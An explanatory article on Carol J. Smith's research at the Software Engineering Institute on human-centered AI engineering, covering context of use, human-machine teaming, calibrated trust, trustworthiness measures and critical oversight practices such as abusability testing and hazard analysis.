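# Carol J. Smith and the human-centered pillar of AI engineering at the Software Engineering Institute

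## The SEI's three pillars and Smith's part in them

Carol J. Smith is a researcher in human-machine interaction, the study of how people and machines work together. Much of her published work comes from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center run by Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and funded by the US Department of Defense (DoD). In June 2021 the SEI published three white papers on what it calls AI engineering, the discipline of building, deploying and maintaining AI systems that work in real settings. Each paper covered one "pillar" of the discipline: human-centered AI, scalable AI, and robust and secure AI. Smith was one of six contributors to the human-centered paper, a call for AI that works with and for people.

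### Why a software institute took up AI

The DoD set up the SEI in 1984 to bring engineering discipline to how it built and bought software, as the institute's director, Paul Nielsen, recalled in Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Announces Establishment of AI Division, Names Director* (2021). The SEI is legally a federally funded research and development center, which means the government pays for the work under contract and an outside body, here the university, carries it out. Smith's slides, *Navigating the Complexity of Trust* (2021), open with a notice that cites the DoD contract and states that the views in them are not official government policy. SEI researchers therefore write largely for the military but do not set its rules.

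The SEI added AI engineering to its work in 2018, according to the same slides. The technical case for a new discipline starts from how machine-learning systems differ from conventional programs. Gaston (2021) wrote in *The Beginnings of AI Engineering* that a programmer gives a conventional program explicit instructions, and other engineers can take the program apart and predict what it will do. A machine-learning system gets its behavior from data. Its workings are opaque, and engineers learn how it behaves mostly by trying it out, so they know least about the situations nobody thought to try. Matt Gaston, who became the first director of the SEI's AI Division in July 2021, held that the older engineering practices were still critical but left gaps. Nielsen described the goal as turning AI systems from one-off, custom-made solutions into repeatable ones.

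The institute also argued, more bluntly, that most AI projects fail. In the notice for an April 2021 webcast, the Software Engineering Institute (2021) said that around 85% of projects never get from concept to implementation, citing "recent estimates" without naming them. In another notice that September, the Software Engineering Institute (2021) asked why most AI deployments fail but gave no number. Even if the unsourced 85% figure were right, it is not obvious what it would measure, since a team that drops an AI project in its first month because a spreadsheet does the job has arguably made a good engineering decision.

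That last judgment is close to the first of the SEI's own recommendations. In 2019 Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya, in *AI Engineering*, published 11 "foundational practices" for decision makers, and the list opens by telling them to make sure that AI can and should solve their problem, and that nothing simpler would. The other ten are:

- Put subject-matter experts, data scientists and data architects inside the software team.
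- Take data seriously, including its possible bias and the chance that an adversary will exploit it.
- Choose algorithms for what the model must do, and ignore their popularity.
- Secure the system through continuous monitoring and mitigation.
- Define checkpoints, so that the team can recover an earlier state, trace a result or justify a decision.
- Use people's experience of the system to keep validating and changing the models.
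- Design for ambiguity in the output.
- Couple components loosely, so that engineers can replace one without rebuilding the rest.
- Commit enough time and expertise for change over the system's whole life.
- Treat ethics as a matter of software design as well as policy.

Most of this is advice about data and architecture, but two of the practices anticipate the human-centered pillar. The one on user experience recommends keeping humans involved even where people rarely touch the system, because somebody has to make the practical and moral judgments that programmers cannot code. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. The practice on ethics covers everything from data collection to the uses of the finished system, such as autonomous military drones. Smith is not an author of this document. Her framework for trustworthy AI appeared separately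 in the same year.

### The three pillars

Gaston traces the pillars to a 2019 workshop on AI engineering for defense and national security. By October 2020 the SEI was using all three terms in public: its announcement of a national initiative with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, gave the goals as "scalable, robust and secure, and human-centered AI", in the text that AIwire (2020) republished. The June 2021 papers gave each pillar three focus areas. Smith (2022), in *DoD Responsible AI (RAI) Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, lists them together:

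| Pillar | What it asks of a system | Focus areas |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centered | Work with, and for, people | Understanding the context of use and sensing changes in it over time; scoping and facilitating human-machine teaming; methods, mechanisms and mindsets for critical oversight |
| Scalable | Accommodate the size, speed and complexity of the mission | Scalable management of data and models; enterprise scalability of development and deployment; scalable algorithms and infrastructure |
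| Robust and secure | Operate reliably under uncertainty or threat | Robustness of components and systems; design for the security challenges of modern AI; testing, evaluation and analysis |

Scale in this scheme covers small devices as well as large models. Gaston's slides pair a chart of the fast-growing computation behind large models with the Black Hornet Nano, a hand-sized military drone on which size, weight and power limit what a model can do. The slides also group security attacks by result. An attacker can make a system learn the wrong thing by corrupting its training data, do the wrong thing by altering its input, or reveal the wrong thing by extracting private information from it.

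In the human-centered pillar, context of use means the people, tasks, surroundings and conditions involved in using a system, which shift after release. Human-machine teaming means that a person and a system depend on each other to finish a task. Critical oversight covers the ways people question, monitor and correct a system throughout its life. The SEI's phrase includes "mindsets", so a procedure that nobody takes seriously would not count as oversight.

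A semi-autonomous car can show how a design might satisfy two pillars and fail the third. Gaston uses one of its components, image segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. He names two standard measures. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that the model labels correctly. Intersection over union takes one class at a time and divides the area where the model's label and the true label overlap by the area that either of them covers:

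IoU = |predicted ∩ true| / |predicted ∪ true|

The choice between pixel accuracy and intersection over union matters a good deal. Suppose a pedestrian fills 5,000 pixels of a one-million-pixel image, and the model labels the pedestrian as road and everything else correctly. Its pixel accuracy is 99.5%, but its intersection over union for pedestrians is zero. Gaston argues that whichever measure a team uses, it has to weigh accuracy against robustness, the computation required, the threat, how well people can interpret the result, and the mission.

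Suppose the engineers get all of that right. The model finds pedestrians, runs on the car's own computer and takes updates across a fleet of thousands, so the car is scalable. It copes with heavy rain and with stickers someone has put on a stop sign, so it is robust and secure. After forty uneventful minutes, the driver is looking out of the side window when the car meets a blocked lane it cannot handle. The car sounds a chime and gives the driver two seconds to take the wheel.

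The car fails as a human-centered design in all three focus areas, even though no component has broken. The team tested handovers with alert drivers, which was the wrong context of use. The chime gave no information about the obstruction, so the driver and car could not work as a team. The fault will also go uncorrected unless someone has the job of reviewing near misses. In *Implementing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, Smith (2022) describes how a semi-autonomous vehicle avoids an obstruction, in steps that include explaining, handing off, assessing and learning as well as acting. A more accurate model would not obviously help the driver in the example, who might pay even less attention because the car would hand over less often.

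The pillars overlap. Gaston lists one research topic, classifier calibration, under "Robust (and Human-Centered) AI". A classifier is well calibrated if the confidence it reports matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a statistical property that engineers can measure without involving users, but it matters largely because a person will read the reported confidence and decide whether to act on it.

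The human-centered paper seems to have supplied mainly an agenda rather than a method, judging by SEI slides that cite it. The slides, Van Deusen and Dzombak's *Human-Centered AI* (2021), take four difficulties from the paper: the technology keeps changing; close dependence between people and machines creates problems of trust and transparency; people will use these systems in unfamiliar and unpredictable settings; and developers lack guidelines for how much oversight an ethical system needs. Rachel Dzombak, who led the SEI's work on AI engineering and contributed to the paper, told the press that the three papers "state the open questions we see in the field" (Edwards, 2021, *Carnegie Mellon's SEI Unveils White Papers on 3 Pillars of AI Engineering*). Papers with that aim are unlikely to contain a tested procedure.

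### The ethical principles behind the human-centered pillar

According to Edwards, the SEI presented the human-centered pillar as a way to ensure that developers build AI in line with the ethical principles of the DoD and other agencies. The DoD had adopted its principles on February 24, 2020, some sixteen months before the white papers. There are five, and Smith reproduces their text, which comes to this:

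- **Responsible.** DoD personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and they remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- **Equitable.** The department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable.** The relevant personnel understand the technology and how people developed and operate it, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
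- **Reliable.** Each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses across its whole life.
- **Governable.** Engineers design AI to fulfill its intended function, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to let people disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

These sentences commit the department to outcomes but leave others to work out how to reach them. A project manager told to use "appropriate" judgment and care, for instance, still doesn't know who should review a model or how often. The focus area on critical oversight is meant to fill such gaps. But the principles only partly match the human-centered pillar. The reliable principle requires testing for safety and security, which belongs at least as much to the robust and secure pillar, and the ability to switch a system off depends partly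 on ordinary hardware and software design. The human-centered pillar adds a focus on the person who has to notice a problem and decide to switch the system off.

### Who wrote the human-centered paper

The resource list in Smith's November 2021 slides credits the white paper to six "contributors": Hollen Barmer, Rachel Dzombak, Matt Gaston, Jay Palat, Frank Redner and Carol J. Smith. The names are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't indicate how much each person contributed. Rosenfeld Media's *Operationalizing Responsible, Human-Centered AI*, a reading list for a talk, shortens the credit to "Barmer, Hollen, et al.", which could give the impression that Barmer was the lead author.

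The paper is collective work, so an idea in it can be credited to Smith only if other evidence ties it to her. The best such evidence is her signed work from before June 2021. Later slides are weaker evidence because SEI colleagues drew on common material. In November 2021, for example, Smith suggested that teams open difficult conversations by asking "What do we value?" and "Who could be hurt?", and Van Deusen and Dzombak put the same two questions in their own slides that year.

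### Smith's career

Smith came to AI from user experience (UX), the practice of studying how people use a product and redesigning it to suit them. She began her career in 2001 and holds a master's degree in human-computer interaction from DePaul University, according to her IA Conference speaker biography, *Carol J. Smith*. She began researching ethics and people's experience of AI systems and autonomous vehicles in 2015, according to a profile on the website of ICSE, a software engineering conference. The profile also lists her as a member of the working group for IEEE P7008, a standards project on "nudging", the use of design to steer people's behavior. She has been an officer and conference chair of UXPA, a professional association for UX practitioners.

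By April 2020 Smith was a senior research scientist in human-machine interaction at the SEI's Emerging Technology Center (Software Engineering Institute, 2020). That center started the institute's AI engineering work, and the AI Division grew out of it a year later. She also taught as an adjunct at Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute. In 2022 she joined the advisory council and interim leadership team of the university's Responsible AI Initiative. That September, she and two colleagues gave a webcast on the three pillars and how the pillars can help defense and security agencies adopt and develop AI (Software Engineering Institute, 2022).

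Smith moved to a leading post after the white paper. The Software Engineering Institute (2023) still called her a senior research scientist in October 2023. The title slide of *Letting Go of the Numbers*, a keynote by Smith (2024), reads "Trust Lab Lead & Principal Research Scientist, AI Division", and UXPA Boston listed her in the same role that year. Her IA Conference biography gives the same post and lists her research as development practices that make AI trustworthy, human-centered and responsible. The biography is undated, but it refers to her ten years of work on AI and other complex technologies, which suggests a date of about 2025 if counted from 2015. Whether she still holds the post in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

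## Designing for context, teamwork and calibrated trust

The same output from an AI system can be right for one person and wrong for another. In several talks, Smith asks whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable, and in her 2024 keynote she also asks whether a scientist or a grocer will use the system. A classifier that labels every tomato "fruit" would satisfy a botanist but put the tomatoes on the wrong shelf in a shop. Testing accuracy on the images alone could not settle which label to use, so designers following the human-centered pillar study the context of use.

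### Three sources of complexity

In her 2022 slides, Smith names the surroundings, what the people can do, and what the AI system can do as three sources of complexity in a context. All three change after release. Her 2024 examples are weather and adversaries for the surroundings, fatigue and situational awareness for the people, and data drift, poisoning and outright failure for the system. Data drift means incoming data gradually moves away from the training data, and poisoning means an attacker corrupts the data.

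Smith advised in 2021 that teams research the context, design for a whole system of work instead of a single task, and test prototypes where people will use them. Developers often skip these steps. Researchers cited in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) noted that evaluating AI systems in real-world contexts was neither required nor customary. They wanted field research before and alongside the technical tests. The report's positive example is a group of clinical support tools whose developers repeatedly consulted the people who would use them.

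Smith's first questions about people are who will use the system, how well they accept the current one, what problems they already have, and when and where they work. Interviews can help answer some of these questions but are less likely to show what a tired analyst does with the fortieth alert of a night shift, so someone has to observe the work.

Research on the system's capabilities starts with its data. Smith uses the example of an image collection of the spotted lanternfly, an insect that changes appearance as it matures. She asks which life stages and locations the collection covers. A model trained only on adults could score very well on a test set of adults and still miss the young insects that a farmer most wants to find early.

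Noticing that conditions have changed is harder. Smith takes three questions from the white paper: how the person and the AI learn that the context has shifted, how they keep the purpose of the operation clear, and how they adapt. In her keynote, she lists causes of a shift, including degraded sensors, unidentified biases, changes in the data pipeline, rare cases and new classes of object.

A system's own output is an unreliable warning that new classes have appeared. An ordinary classifier assigns every image to a class on a fixed list, so it may give an unlisted kind of vehicle the nearest available label, sometimes with high confidence. Engineers therefore need a separate check, such as comparing the statistics of incoming images with those of the training images. Smith calls for continuous monitoring of this sort. People and software can catch different problems, since a person sees mud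 on the lens at once and software can detect a drift spread over ten thousand images that nobody would spot by eye.

A change of purpose, by contrast, may leave the data looking normal. If a drone crew switches from mapping flooded roads to searching for survivors, the model will keep finding roads accurately, and only the crew will know that roads no longer matter.

### The driver and the blocked lane

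Human-machine teaming is the pillar's second focus area. In *How IAs Can Shape the Future of AI Human Collaboration*, a talk with Duane Degler to information architects, Smith (2021) described people and AI systems as "(somewhat) autonomous entities" that must coordinate and negotiate. In slides based on the talk, a joint activity begins with a catalyst, continues through communication, negotiation and coordination, and ends in some form of closure.

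In Smith's scenario of the semi-autonomous vehicle and the obstruction, the steps are identify, instruct, hand off, assess, act, explain and learn. "Identify" appears three times and "act" twice, as one would expect if the vehicle and the driver both keep rechecking the road. The table shows one possible version of the scenario, with the blocked lane from the earlier example but a better handover.

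| Step | What happens | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Sensors detect an obstruction 300 meters ahead, and the software finds no safe way past. | Rain hides the obstruction, or the model gives it the wrong label. |
| Instruct | The car slows, and a display tells the driver to look up and take the wheel. | The driver takes the message for a routine reminder. |
| Hand off | The car releases the steering once it detects the driver's hands. | The driver believes the car is still steering. |
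| Assess | The driver checks the obstruction, the next lane and the traffic behind. | The driver has not watched the road for half an hour and misses a motorcycle. |
| Act | The driver steers around the obstruction. | Lane-keeping software resists the turn. |
| Explain | The display gives the reason for the handover. | The text appears in mid-maneuver, when nobody can read it. |
| Learn | Engineers review the event, and the driver learns a limit of the car. | Nobody reviews it, or the driver concludes that the car copes with everything. |

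Much of this depends on how much time the driver has. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 meters a second, so 300 meters gives the driver nearly 11 seconds, and more if the car slows. The two-second warning in the earlier example gave the driver 56 meters.

The assessment is probably the weakest step, because the driver has to rebuild a picture of the road in those few seconds. Human-factors researchers call this picture situation awareness. The standard definition, which the National Academies take from Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving the elements around you, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A driver who looks up and sees a stopped truck has reached the first level. Steering safely around it takes all three, plus knowing what the car is about to do. Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance.

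Smith borrows two tests for such moments from Sidney Dekker and David Woods: how observable the machine's behavior is, and how easily a person can direct it, "even (or especially) during busy, novel episodes". She adds a rule from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that it should be easy to get into a safe state and hard to get into a hazardous one. A car would follow this rule by slowing down and pulling over when the driver fails to respond, but breaks it by passing control to a distracted driver at full speed.

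An explanation before the handover uses up seconds that the driver needs. It can wait until afterwards, but then it is too late to help with this obstruction, though it may change how closely the driver watches the road next week.

### What calibrated trust means

How closely the driver watches depends on trust. Smith places trust on a continuum, which she credits to a 2012 handbook chapter by Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and may lead to misuse, as when a driver reads email in a car that needs supervision. Distrust falls short of what the system can do and may lead to disuse, as when a nurse silences a monitor that is usually right. Calibrated trust matches the system's capabilities and leads to appropriate use. A designer who only tries to raise trust will therefore make things worse for people who already trust the system too much.

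In November 2021 Smith defined trust as the confidence in positive outcomes that leads a person to give another party control of something significant. That confidence is based on evidence of benevolence, integrity and ability. Trust should change when the context or the evidence changes.

The definition has two weaknesses. It fits a colleague better than a car, since it is hard to say what would count as evidence of a car's benevolence. In 2022 and 2024 Smith wrote of evidence of a system's "capability and integrity", which is easier to apply. The definition also ties a belief to an act, though either can occur without the other. A soldier under orders may hand control to a system without any confidence in it, and a driver who is confident in a system may keep steering because driving is fun. A team that measures only how often people hand over control would misjudge both people's confidence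 in the system.

Smith distinguishes two ways trust changes. It can respond to an event, such as a near miss, or to periodic evidence, and it can decay when no evidence arrives. One of the two papers she cites for this distinction classifies how Internet of Things systems compute trust, so the distinction may describe software better than people. The driver in the example might well drift toward overtrust instead after forty uneventful minutes.

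Her slides also chart trust over time, from first experience through teaming to later change, with overtrust and distrust as the extremes. Smith credits the chart to *User Trust Dynamics*, a 2017 study by Kun Yu and colleagues of how trust varies with system performance. The chart has no numbers, so a designer could not use it to predict how many failures would make a particular user distrust a system.

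Smith's 2022 slides state that if designers make a system transparent about its limitations, "humans will gain calibrated levels of trust". This is too confident, because a driver can read a list of a car's limitations the day it arrives and forget them by the first snowfall. Smith was more careful in her 2021 talk, where she warned that explainability "isn't magic" and that transparency isn't clarity. In the notice for a podcast with Smith, the Software Engineering Institute (2023) emphasized managing expectations of what AI can realistically deliver.

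### Measuring trustworthiness

People's trust can match a system's capabilities only if somebody knows what those capabilities are. In her 2024 keynote, Smith calls the usual performance measures necessary but "not adequate". These measures include accuracy, precision (the share of the system's detections that are correct), recall (the share of real cases that it detects), speed and scalability. She compares them to the measures used for an overnight flight from the United States to Rome. The plane landed more than 20 minutes early and used less fuel, so it was a good flight by those measures, but the passengers got a late meal, less sleep and an uncomfortable night.

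Smith proposes five measures of trustworthiness: fairness, likelihood of failure, explainability, usability and usage. Fairness concerns whether unwanted bias leads to inequitable outcomes. Explainability concerns how the system reaches its decisions, and it can expose a right answer that rests on the wrong reason. Smith shows gymnastics photographs that a model correctly labeled "balance beam", then a horizontal bar that it gave the same label. The model may have learned to recognize gymnasiums. In her high-stakes version, "Carol" was in town during a protest, and the system wrongly predicts that she organized it.

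Usability concerns whether people can operate the system, and usage concerns whether they actually use it. Usage is the hardest of the five to interpret because heavy use could mean that a system is good or that its users overtrust it, and light use could mean that it is bad or that they distrust it. Interpreting usage therefore also requires an independent measure of the system's performance.

The keynote's title, *Letting Go of the Numbers*, overstates its argument. Likelihood of failure is a number, and engineers can count usage. Smith closes with the milder advice to rely more on qualitative information and let go of "some of" the numbers. She offers no rule for weighing the five measures against each other, so a team whose system is fair but hard to use must decide for itself whether to release it.

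The most concrete guidance is about likelihood of failure. One slide, from research led by Eric Heim at the SEI, shows two detections with confidence scores of 0.2203 and 0.9637. Its advice is to focus on the car on the right and use additional resources to confirm. The scores would give an analyst with ten minutes and one spare camera a reason to act on the 0.9637 detection first and point the camera at the other.

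All this assumes that the scores are well calibrated in the statistical sense, so that about 36 of every 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9637 will be wrong. If dust on the lens cuts the share of correct detections to 70% but the scores don't change, the analyst will still expect 36 errors and get 300. The scores may still rank the detections correctly and so help the analyst decide what to look at first, but it is now dangerous to use them to decide what nobody needs to check. The four decimal places add to the problem, since distinguishing 0.9637 from 0.9638 would take millions of test cases.

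A badly calibrated score can therefore lead people to trust a system too much or too little even when they are doing everything right. The shifts Smith lists, from failing sensors to new classes of object, are also the conditions in which a score checked in the laboratory is least likely to stay calibrated.

### Tool or teammate

Some researchers reject the idea that people and AI can be a team. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the dispute to the early 1960s, when J.C.R. Licklider wanted a computer that people could think with as they would with a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart wanted a system that would extend a person's own abilities. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is today's best-known advocate of treating AI as a tool. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay with the same title as the SEI's white paper, Shneiderman (2021) predicted that future technologies would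 more likely be "supertools and active appliances" than teammates, partners or collaborators. The essay appeared months before the white paper and does not address Smith.

Shneiderman argues that people are responsible for what happens when they use a machine, so they must be able to anticipate what it will do. He objects that a design that imitates a colleague makes this harder and suggests feelings and intentions that computers don't have. He blames designs that put autonomy first for harms including fatal self-driving accidents and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. His example of good design is the digital camera, which contains a great deal of AI and still lets users take the picture they want. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) generalizes this by treating automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that a designer can aim for a high level of both.

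Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, that machines must act as "effective teammates rather than mere tools". Smith's position is somewhere between the two. Her framework requires that people keep ultimate control, that they can override significant decisions, and that a system identify itself as AI. A machine that meets those conditions is a teammate with far less authority than the people it works with. An article in Communications of the ACM defends the word "co-pilot" on similar grounds, since the pilot assigns the co-pilot's duties, can withdraw them, and keeps ultimate responsibility for the flight.

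Smith has a good reply to the charge that teaming gives control away, but a weaker defense of the word "negotiation". A driver with seconds to spare should not have to negotiate with a car. Shneiderman asks whether the person can anticipate what the machine will do next, and that question is a quicker way to find the fault in a bad handover than the language of teamwork. But his camera example is an easy case, because a photographer has time to compose the picture and loses little if it comes out blurred. A driver may have full formal control of a car and no time to use it.

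### Do human-AI teams perform better?

Both positions assume that keeping a person involved is worth the trouble. Experiments can test this for performance, provided that they compare the team with the person alone and also with the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did so for generative AI in October 2026, using AI agents to gather 1,955 results from 420 papers. They report Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

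g = (team's mean score − comparison's mean score) / standard deviation

Teams beat people working alone by 0.53, a medium-sized gain, but did worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The loss is based on only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The same three researchers had found the same pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI, with a gain of 0.64 over people alone and a loss of 0.23 against the better of the two.

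The results of the 2024 analysis, as given in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the team outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Tong gives an example of the second case, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the person alone 55%, and the two together 69%.

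*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how such losses can arise. People accept a wrong recommendation because the system seems authoritative, reject a right one because they don't understand it, step in where the AI was doing better without them, or stop paying attention after a long run of correct answers. Most of these are failures of calibrated trust, so the results support Smith's diagnosis. They give less support to the idea that transparency will fix the problem. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but not with larger gains over whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Dividing the work so that the person and the AI handled different subtasks was associated with better results on both comparisons. They treat these links as exploratory because the experiments differed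 in many other ways.

In 2022 and again in 2024, Smith listed activities at which humans are "(still) better": exposing and recognizing bias, identifying downstream impacts, judgment, responding to change, socio-political nuance and considering context. The list comes from a paper she wrote with Amanda Muller on *perceptions* of how to divide functions between humans and AI, which is weaker support than a measurement of who performs better.

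"Judgment" fares worst against the newer evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI alone significantly outperformed people alone in decision tasks. But experimenters could score those tasks, and most of the other abilities on the list are hard to score. A pooled result across hundreds of different tasks cannot show whether an officer foresees the political effects of a strike better than a model does. Responding to change is also hard to study in an experiment whose task stays the same throughout. Most of the list is therefore unproven rather than refuted, and a team would be unwise to assign work by it. Smith herself cites Dekker and Woods's paper on such lists, "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?" (MABA-MABA is short for "men are better at, machines are better at"). It is safer to test the person, the system and the pair on the actual task, and to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

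## Critical oversight: anticipating harm and keeping people responsible

Critical oversight is the SEI's term for deciding which harms to look for and who may stop a system that causes them. Testing the person, the system and the pair can show how often something goes wrong, but someone still has to make these decisions. Smith's own contribution to the human-centered pillar is easiest to identify here, because she had published on critical oversight as sole author two years before the white paper.

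In *Designing Trustworthy AI*, Smith (2019) proposed a framework for development teams. She based it on a review of existing codes of ethics and good practice in human-computer interaction and software development, not on an experiment. In March 2020 she followed it with a post on the SEI's blog and a downloadable "Checklist and Agreement".

Smith meant teams to pair the framework with a set of ethical principles. In *Engaging with Ethics to Make Trustworthy Experiences*, Smith (2022) suggested the Montréal Declaration, whose ten principles include solidarity and democratic participation. For other audiences, she has suggested the DoD's five principles. Leaving the choice of principles open makes the framework easy to adopt, but a hospital and a weapons manufacturer could both work through the checklist honestly and set very different limits on what is acceptable.

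### The four parts of the framework

A system must be *accountable to humans*, in Smith's words. People keep ultimate control, and a person makes the final decision wherever someone's life, quality of life, health or reputation is at stake. The system must explain any significant decision it makes, and people must be able to override, appeal and reverse that decision. The team must also define which responsibilities belong to the system and which to people.

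Overriding, appealing and reversing protect different people at different times. Suppose a bank's software decides to freeze an account for suspected fraud. An employee can override the decision before it takes effect, and the customer can appeal afterwards. The bank can then reverse the freeze, but that won't undo a rent payment the customer missed because of it. An air strike cannot be reversed, so Smith's rule, taken literally, forbids leaving that decision to a system, however accurate the system is.

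The team must also be *cognizant of speculative risks and benefits*. It identifies good uses, malicious uses and unintended consequences, prevents the harms it can, and plans how to respond to the rest. In a 2020 podcast interview, Experiencing Data's *What Can Carol Smith’s Ethical AI Work at the DoD Teach Us*, Smith said this work has to start with the project because some design decisions are hard to change later. She compared it to accessibility, which teams also tend to postpone.

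To make a system *respectful and secure*, the team collects only the data it needs, protects that data, and considers fairness and accessibility. Smith also wants security that people can understand, because they will write their password on a sticky note if logging in is too difficult.

An *honest and usable* system identifies itself as AI. Its makers tell people who built it, where the data came from and what its limits are, and they "overcommunicate" about problems. Smith described the goal of this transparency as "engendering trust" in January 2022 and, more precisely, as "calibrated trust" in slides later that year. She told Experiencing Data about an organization that knew its system was biased against certain candidates. Its staff stopped using the system for those candidates but kept using it for others, where it saved time.

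### Why Smith doesn't try to remove all bias

Smith holds that every system has some form of bias and that complete objectivity is a misleading ideal. Bias can even be useful, as when a collection of lanternfly photographs is deliberately made up mostly of young insects to give farmers an early warning. Smith writes that the goal is to reduce "unintended and/or harmful bias".

Harm is a better test than intent of whether a bias is acceptable. In her essay *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences*, Smith recounts how Amazon's experimental recruiting system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Nobody seems to have intended that. But if a landlord deliberately built a filter to exclude families with children, the bias would be intended and still unacceptable. Somebody has to decide which biases are harmful, and Smith's definition does not specify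 who.

Deleting sensitive information doesn't solve the problem either. In her 2024 keynote, Smith warned that removing obvious indicators such as gender or zip code makes bias harder to track, while less visible indicators remain in the data. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants and approves 60% of the men and 40% of the women. If it deletes the gender column, it will see only the overall approval rate of 50%, and its model may still infer gender from job titles or shopping habits.

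The essay's more practical standard is that a system should be less biased than the colleagues who would otherwise do the work, and that its makers should disclose the bias that remains. An employer with good records of past decisions could make that comparison. But the standard is undemanding where the colleagues are badly biased. Smith told Experiencing Data that it is "nonsense" to expect AI to remove existing bias from mortgage lending.

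### Finding the misuse in a parcel tracker

Smith borrowed her main exercises for anticipating harm. Dan Brown, a designer, popularized "abusability testing", in which a team works out how people could abuse its product. Casey Fiesler, who teaches technology ethics, devised an exercise in which participants invent a story about a technology for an episode of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. Smith's contribution was to put these exercises into a development process with principles, a checklist and a plan for responding.

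Smith presents abusability testing as three steps: stating the value of the technology, listing its vulnerabilities, and writing an abuse scenario. People who get stuck can use prompts such as "You've been hacked" or a question about what happens when the electricity fails.

Smith's worked example is SmartPackage, an imagined home service that lets customers stop worrying about online orders. It tracks each parcel, sends an alert with a picture when the parcel arrives, and manages returns. The team first decides what the customer controls, including notifications and the camera, and whether the system or the customer adds new vendors. The team also asks who can see the pictures, the address and the contents of each shipment.

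The team then adds a feature that lets SmartPackage report delivery problems, and looks for ways it could go wrong. In Smith's *Black Mirror* episode, the designers assumed one person per household. In shared homes, SmartPackage refuses parcels meant for other people and reports them to the carriers as errors. Her slide ends with "And then…", and workshop participants continue the story.

In one continuation, a controlling partner holds the account, watches the camera and has the other partner's parcels sent back. Smith gave a similar example on the podcast, in which a violent partner moves out but still has the passwords to the smart thermostat and speakers, and uses them to make the home unbearable. Usability tests with account holders would miss both cases, because the product is easy for the abuser to use.

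Smith then asks who can report misuse, to whom, who can turn the system off, who is notified, and what the consequences are. She leaves the answers for SmartPackage open. A team might fill them in like this:

| Question | Possible answer for SmartPackage |
|---|---|
| Who can report a problem? | Anyone whose parcel is affected, including housemates and guests without an account. |
| To whom? | A company employee with the authority to suspend a feature. Reports do not go to the account holder, who may be the abuser. |
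| Who can turn it off? | The account holder can turn it off in one home, and the engineer on duty can do so everywhere. The engineer can stop the refusals and leave tracking on. |
| Who is notified? | The carriers, the sellers and everyone whose parcel the system refused. |
| What are the consequences? | If the whole service goes down, some customers will miss an alert about medicine on the doorstep, so the company sends text messages instead. |

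The last row matters because switching a system off can also hurt people. In *Intentionally Ethical AI Experiences*, Smith asks who loses access and who loses service. But the essay also recommends shutting a system down when it behaves unexpectedly and its creators are unsure why. That is reasonable for a parcel tracker, but a team whose software helps run a hospital ward would need a safe fallback first. Engineers who work with opaque models are often unsure why something happened, so they could face this decision often.

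### Why teams skip hazard analysis

Engineers in aviation and other regulated industries use formal methods called hazard analysis to anticipate accidents. In fault tree analysis, for example, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) looked at how people who build AI systems use such methods.

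The researchers approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals, and interviewed eight of them for 30 minutes each. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught AI software engineering. They took notes during the interviews and extracted quotations and comments for a qualitative analysis.

All the interviewees thought it important to consider hazards, but only one mentioned a formal, tracked process at their company. Unregulated companies had little incentive to do the work, and some organizations avoided looking for hazards because knowing about them could make the organization culpable. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets that someone had to update by hand. One participant had invented a method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule.

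Machine learning made the job harder because analysts could not easily break an opaque model into components to find the source of a problem, and no team could test every situation the model would encounter. Smaller companies often considered only the model and not the product around it. One team usually left its designer out of hazard discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although designers may know most about how people will misunderstand a system.

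Eight interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Martelaro and colleagues acknowledge that the participants were probably more interested in safety than most engineers. Two of the eight asked to see the questions in advance, and the researchers suspected that fear of liability kept others from taking part. If so, the study may have missed the companies with the worst practices.

The interviews were the first of four planned phases, to be followed by a survey, prototypes of new tools, and tests with practitioners. The 2022 paper therefore gives reasons existing methods go unused, but no evidence that an easier method would make products safer.

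### Can a checklist change a project?

A team can complete a checklist without changing anything. One consultant told Martelaro and colleagues that some organizations conduct hazard analysis mainly to placate newer employees. Their paper also cites a 2020 review by Thilo Hagendorff, who found that AI ethics guidelines lacked technical detail and means of enforcement, and had an insignificant influence on developers' decisions.

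Smith accepts much of this. She and her co-authors write that adopting a set of ethics "is not enough" without guidance, tools and processes. She presents the checklist as a way to start difficult conversations, so its value would lie in what people say while filling it in. She wants leaders to make it safe for staff to raise problems, and in 2024 she proposed rewarding people who find "ethics bugs".

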